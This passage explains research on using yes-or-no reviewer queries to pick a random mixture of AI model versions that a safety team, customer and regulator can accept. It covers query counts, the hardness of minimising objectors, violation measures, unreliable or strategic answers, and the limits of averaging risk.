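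Choo and colleagues assume that all scores and bars, on a scale from 0 to 1, are multiples of some small step ε. A turning point is then a fraction with a denominator of at most 1/ε. Two different such fractions are at least ε² apart, so only one will fit in a range no wider than ε²/2, and the developer can stop halving the range at that width. The table shows how many questions this takes for one reviewer.

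| Candidates | Steps of 1/10 | Steps of 1/32 | Steps of 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 13 | 17 |
| 3 | 19 | 25 | 33 |
| 10 | 82 | 109 | 145 |

Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because there might be only one mixture that two reviewers both accept. If that mixture could lie anywhere between two candidates, no finite number of yes-or-no answers would be sure to find it. But if true scores and bars differ from the assumed values by up to ε, a mixture that seems acceptable may fall short of a reviewer's true bar by up to 2ε. If scores and bars on a scale from 0 to 10 are accurate only to within one point, the shortfall could be two points, which is too much for a safety decision.

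### A mixture that everyone approves, or proof that none exists

Choo and colleagues considered deployments that need every reviewer's approval. The developer could find every reviewer's boundary and then calculate whether any mixture satisfies them all, but this often takes more questions than necessary. In their procedure, the developer instead chooses a mixture that satisfies all the boundaries found so far and asks the remaining reviewers about it. If they all approve, the search is over. If one rejects it, the developer finds that reviewer's boundary, chooses a new mixture and asks again. If no mixture satisfies the boundaries found so far, none can satisfy the whole panel.

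In the chatbot example, the developer might first propose the cautious version alone. The safety team approves and the customer rejects, so the developer finds the customer's boundary, a 58.3% share of the cautious version, and proposes that mix. The safety team approves again, but the regulator rejects. The regulator's boundary is 75%, so no mix satisfies both the customer and the regulator. The developer has proved that agreement is impossible without finding the safety team's limit.

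Without the regulator, the search would have stopped at a cautious share of 58.3%, with refusals exactly at the customer's limit. The procedure tends to choose mixtures at the limit of what one party accepts, where a small measurement error or a slight change in usage breaks a requirement. Once a developer knows which mixtures are acceptable, it would do better to choose one near the middle of that range, such as 54%.

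The proof covers only the candidates on the list, so the developer can still look for a new one. For example, a third version with 0.2% harmful replies and 9% refusals would satisfy all three parties. By Helly's theorem, if no mixture of m candidates satisfies everyone, then some group of at most m reviewers already has incompatible requirements. Choo and colleagues can identify such a group without asking further questions, which shows the developer where to look.

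With n reviewers, the number of questions grows at most in proportion to n² + nm log(1/ε). The n² term comes from checking each new mixture with the reviewers whose boundaries are still unknown. Five reviewers, three candidates and steps of 1/10 require at most 110 questions. A developer that happened to propose B alone would need only five, because every reviewer approves it.

Choo and colleagues also give a procedure that finds the boundaries of a random sample of reviewers, asks every reviewer whether they accept the resulting mixture, and makes those who object more likely to be in the next sample. With m candidates and n reviewers, the average number of boundaries it must find grows no faster than m³ log n. Ignoring constant factors, the procedure helps with three candidates only if there are more than about 130 reviewers, so it suits a developer with thousands of customers better than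 a small panel.

No procedure can avoid asking nearly everyone, since any reviewer left out might object. Choo and colleagues proved that the number of questions must grow at least in proportion to n, and that a dependence on the logarithm of 1/ε is also unavoidable when there are at least two reviewers. The developer can still avoid many questions by correctly guessing which reviewer is the most restrictive, because it may then need to find only that reviewer's boundary. A wrong guess makes the search longer but doesn't affect the correctness of the answer.

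### Keeping the number of objectors low

When no mixture satisfies everyone, a developer still has to choose what to deploy. Keeping the current system is also a choice, because that system is one of the candidates and someone may object to it. In October 2026, Teh and Goldberg's *Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder Violations from Membership Queries* proposed choosing the mixture with the fewest objectors. In the chatbot example, the minimum is one objector. Only the regulator objects when the cautious share is from 50% to 58.3%, and only the customer objects when it is 75% or more.

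Finding the minimum is hard in general, even for a developer that knows every boundary. Teh and Goldberg proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can always get arbitrarily close to it. (P = NP would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, which most computer scientists doubt.) Their proof starts from a network of points, some of them linked. Each point becomes a candidate, and one reviewer per point demands that its candidate get a certain minimum share of the mixture. For each link, many identical reviewers reject any mixture that gives both ends that much. The best mixture therefore keeps as few points as possible below the minimum share, while keeping at least one end of every link below it. Choosing those points is the *vertex cover* problem, already known to be hard to approximate closely.

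This difficulty arises only with many candidates, so it rarely matters to a safety panel. With three candidates, some best mixture always lies where two boundaries cross, counting the edges of the triangle as boundaries. With 100 reviewers, there are at most 5,253 such points, and a computer can check them all almost instantly. With 30 candidates and the same 100 reviewers, there could be more than 10²⁸ points to check.

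A developer with thousands of customers can ask a random sample of them. If error is measured as a share of everyone affected, the sample size needed for a given error doesn't depend on how many people there are. But with three candidates, the proven guarantee requires the developer to find the boundaries of about 285,000 randomly drawn people, at several questions each, to be 95% sure of coming within ten percentage points of the minimum share of objectors. Much smaller samples came fairly close in Teh and Goldberg's simulations. With 500 people and three candidates, a random sample of 120 led to a mixture with, on average, fewer than ten more objectors than necessary, and a sample of 30 led to 31 to 34 more.

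Consulting a fixed group gives no such protection. Suppose a developer always asks the same 10 people out of 100, all of whom approve any mixture of candidates A and B but reject any mixture that includes C. Whatever the developer deploys, the other 90 might all object, even though a single candidate would have satisfied all 100 people. If it deploys A alone, the other 90 might approve only B alone. If it deploys anything else, they might approve only A alone. Teh and Goldberg proved that, with at least three candidates, no fixed rule for choosing whom to ask can avoid this, even if it takes earlier answers into account and asks each person any number of questions.

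That is a worst case built for the proof. When Teh and Goldberg optimised for 100 randomly chosen people out of 500, there were about eight avoidable objectors on average, against a worst case of 400. But a developer's usual contacts are often its own staff and largest customers, who may differ systematically from everyone else, so choosing people at random is a sensible precaution. The method also counts all objectors equally, so it would overrule a small group with a serious shared objection, whereas a veto rule might protect that group.

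### Keeping the violations small

Only the customer objects to a cautious share of either 75% or 100%, so counting objectors doesn't distinguish the two. But the refusal rate exceeds her limit by two percentage points at 75% and by five at 100%. In November 2026, Teh and Goldberg's *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* proposed minimising the size of the violations instead.

Teh and Goldberg measure how far the mixture would have to move to reach a reviewer's boundary, because yes-or-no answers don't reveal how far it falls short of her bar. With two candidates, this distance is proportional to the share of conversations that would have to switch versions. To satisfy the customer, 16.7% of all conversations would have to switch at a cautious share of 75%, and 41.7% at a cautious share of 100%.

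If v₁ to vₙ are these distances for n reviewers, with 0 for anyone who approves, the quantity to minimise is

[(v₁ᵖ + v₂ᵖ + … + vₙᵖ) / n]^(1/p).

The number p is at least 1. When p = 1, the formula gives the average violation, and larger values of p give more weight to the biggest violations. Once the developer knows the boundaries, this minimum is much easier to compute than the smallest number of objectors.

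In the chatbot example, any cautious share from 58.3% to 75% minimises the average, because every move towards the regulator's boundary is an equal move away from the customer's. For any p above 1, the best share is the midpoint, 66.7%. This share gives 0.37% harmful replies and 11% refusals, so both the regulator and the customer object, whereas minimising the number of objectors would have satisfied one of them.

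If the regulator's cap is a legal requirement, neither result may be acceptable. Teh and Goldberg say that requirements that must hold without exception should limit which mixtures the developer considers. If the cautious share must be at least 75%, the smallest remaining violation is at 75%, where only the customer objects.

The distance also measures changes in routing, not harm. At the midpoint, harmful replies are 22% above the regulator's cap and refusals are 10% above the customer's limit, but the two violations count equally in the formula. A given excess of harmful replies would also count as smaller if the two versions differed more in their rates of such replies, because fewer conversations would then have to switch. A panel that knows the rates should compare those instead.

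### When no number of questions is enough

Even unlimited yes-or-no questions don't always reveal the size of a violation. They do if the reviewer scores at least one candidate above her bar. If every candidate she approves is exactly at her bar, they reveal the size when she rejects only one candidate, but not when she rejects two or more.

Reviewer 5, for example, scores A at 2, B at 6 and C at 5, with a bar of 6. Adding any amount of A or C to B takes the average below 6, so she rejects everything except B alone. She would give all the same answers if she had scored A at 5 and C at 2, so no further question can show that she considers A much worse than C.

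A score can naturally fall exactly on a bar when a reviewer has zero tolerance. If she approves only mixtures that send no requests to a hazardous candidate, her answers show which candidates she considers hazardous but not how hazardous, even though these are the violations whose size matters most.

Teh and Goldberg suggest assuming the largest violation that fits such a reviewer's answers, which is the distance to the nearest mixture she approves. If b of the n reviewers are like this, the result exceeds the true minimum by at most √2 × (b/n)^(1/p). For two reviewers out of 200, that is 0.014 when p = 1 and 0.14 when p = 2, on a scale where no violation exceeds 1.41. No method based on yes-or-no answers can guarantee a gap below about a twenty-fourth of these figures. A panel can avoid the problem by asking such reviewers to score or rank the candidates they reject.

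When answers do reveal the sizes, a random sample of reviewers is again enough. Under the proven bound, though, halving the error takes 4 times as many questions when p = 1 and 16 times as many when p = 2. The developer also has to decide how to divide the questions among reviewers. Teh and Goldberg simulated 1,000 reviewers in five conflicting groups, with ten candidates and a total of 3,200 questions. Of the splits they tried, asking 80 reviewers 40 questions each worked best. Asking 5 reviewers until their boundaries were exact, or asking 320 reviewers ten questions each, gave an error about six times as large.

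### Whether answers are exact, stable and honest

All three papers assume that reviewers never make mistakes. This is reasonable when an automated test with a fixed passing mark gives the answer, but not when a person decides. If each answer has an independent chance of being wrong, the developer can repeat every question and use the majority answer. For one reviewer with ten candidates and a 10% error rate, Teh and Goldberg's formula implies that the developer must ask each of 109 questions 25 times, or 2,725 in total, to be 95% sure that all the majority answers are right. Repetition also doesn't correct persistent mistakes. A person may remember her previous answer, and an AI reviewer with a blind spot will probably miss the same flaw every time.

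Economists have tested follow-up questions in surveys that ask whether people would pay a given price for something without a market price, such as an environmental benefit. The interviewer names a higher price after a yes and a lower one after a no. Hanemann, Loomis and Kanninen, in *Statistical Efficiency of Double‐Bounded Dichotomous Choice Contingent Valuation*, showed that the second question makes the estimates more precise, at least in large samples. But *Estimation using contingent valuation data from a 'dichotomous choice with follow-up' questionnaire* found that the values behind the two answers were highly correlated but not identical, and that treating them as identical could severely distort the estimates.

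One possible reason is that people take the first price as the real cost and a second price as a sign of haggling. A safety reviewer who sees one adjusted mixture after another might also start to bargain, or give in. The developer can announce the whole series in advance to reduce the surprise. It can also present the mixtures out of order and check for contradictions. For example, a customer who rejects a cautious share of 57% and then approves 59% cannot have a fixed limit on refusals.

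Reviewers may also object to randomisation itself. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* describes work by Meyer and colleagues on the "A/B illusion", in which people object to an experiment that randomly assigns two policies, although they would accept either policy for everyone. The half-space model cannot represent this objection, because under the model a reviewer who approves two candidates must approve every mixture of them. A developer can test for the objection by asking a reviewer about a mixture of two candidates they have already approved.

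Dishonest answers are harder to detect because they can be consistent. In the chatbot example without the regulator, the customer could answer as if her limit were 9% instead of 10%. The only mixture left would then be an even split, which gives her 9% refusals instead of 9.6% or 10%. If she claimed 8%, the procedure would wrongly rule out any agreement. Minimising the size of violations creates a similar temptation. If the regulator answered as if its cap were 0.1%, the midpoint would move to a cautious share of 79%, which satisfies its real cap of 0.3%. None of the methods in the three papers protects against such behaviour.

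### When averages are the wrong measure

The half-space model is exact for limits on average rates if routing is random and users behave the same way whichever version they get. It can also represent a reviewer who dislikes risk, because her scores can give extra weight to severe outcomes. But it doesn't fit a reviewer who cares about how much outcomes vary, or about how bad an unlucky day could be.

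The assumption also fails when users try again. If each new conversation has a 45% chance of reaching the permissive version, someone who opens five has a 95% chance of reaching it at least once. An attacker who does this gets nearly all the benefit of the permissive version, even though the average rate of harmful replies looks much lower. Assigning each user permanently to one version would help, unless attackers can open several accounts.

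A mixture also can't satisfy a requirement that no user ever face a particular hazard if it sends any traffic to a version that poses that hazard. Suppose a version gives working instructions for a deadly poison in one of every 100,000 conversations, and the developer sends it only 1% of the traffic. The average rate falls to one in 10 million, but with 50 million conversations a day, about five people would still receive the instructions every day.

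A reviewer can express such a requirement in the model by giving hazardous versions a score of 0 and the others a score of 1, and setting her bar at 1. She then rejects any mixture that includes a hazardous version. But the developer might replace her requirement with a limit on the average, trade it off against other people's limits, or stop the search early and treat a tiny share of hazardous versions as acceptable. Removing every version with that hazard from the list before mixing the rest is safer. Even then, testing can only make it unlikely that a remaining version has the hazard.

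### What each question costs

Researchers count questions because each answer may require work. Neoh and colleagues write that choosing between AI systems can require model calls, benchmark runs and human evaluation, and Teh and Goldberg note that one answer can take an evaluation run or a human review. A reviewer who spent two hours reading transcripts for each of 109 questions would need more than five working weeks.

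Questions near the boundary take the most testing to answer, and they become more common as the search narrows the range. To distinguish a harmful-reply rate of 0.46% from a limit of 0.5% by two standard errors, an evaluator would need about 114,000 risky prompts. When the limits are on average rates, the evaluator can reduce the testing by running each version once on a large set of prompts and calculating the rate of any mixture from the results. Answering the 109 questions about ten candidates would then take ten evaluation runs.

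Long series of questions therefore make the most sense when the answers are automatic and the standard behind them is private, as with a customer who won't share her test data. They make much less sense for a small panel of people who can explain their views. With three candidates and whole-number scores out of ten, finding a reviewer's boundary can take 19 questions, but she could state it in four numbers, a score for each candidate and a bar. If she finds it hard to give numbers, a few questions about realistic mixtures may still help her work out her bar.
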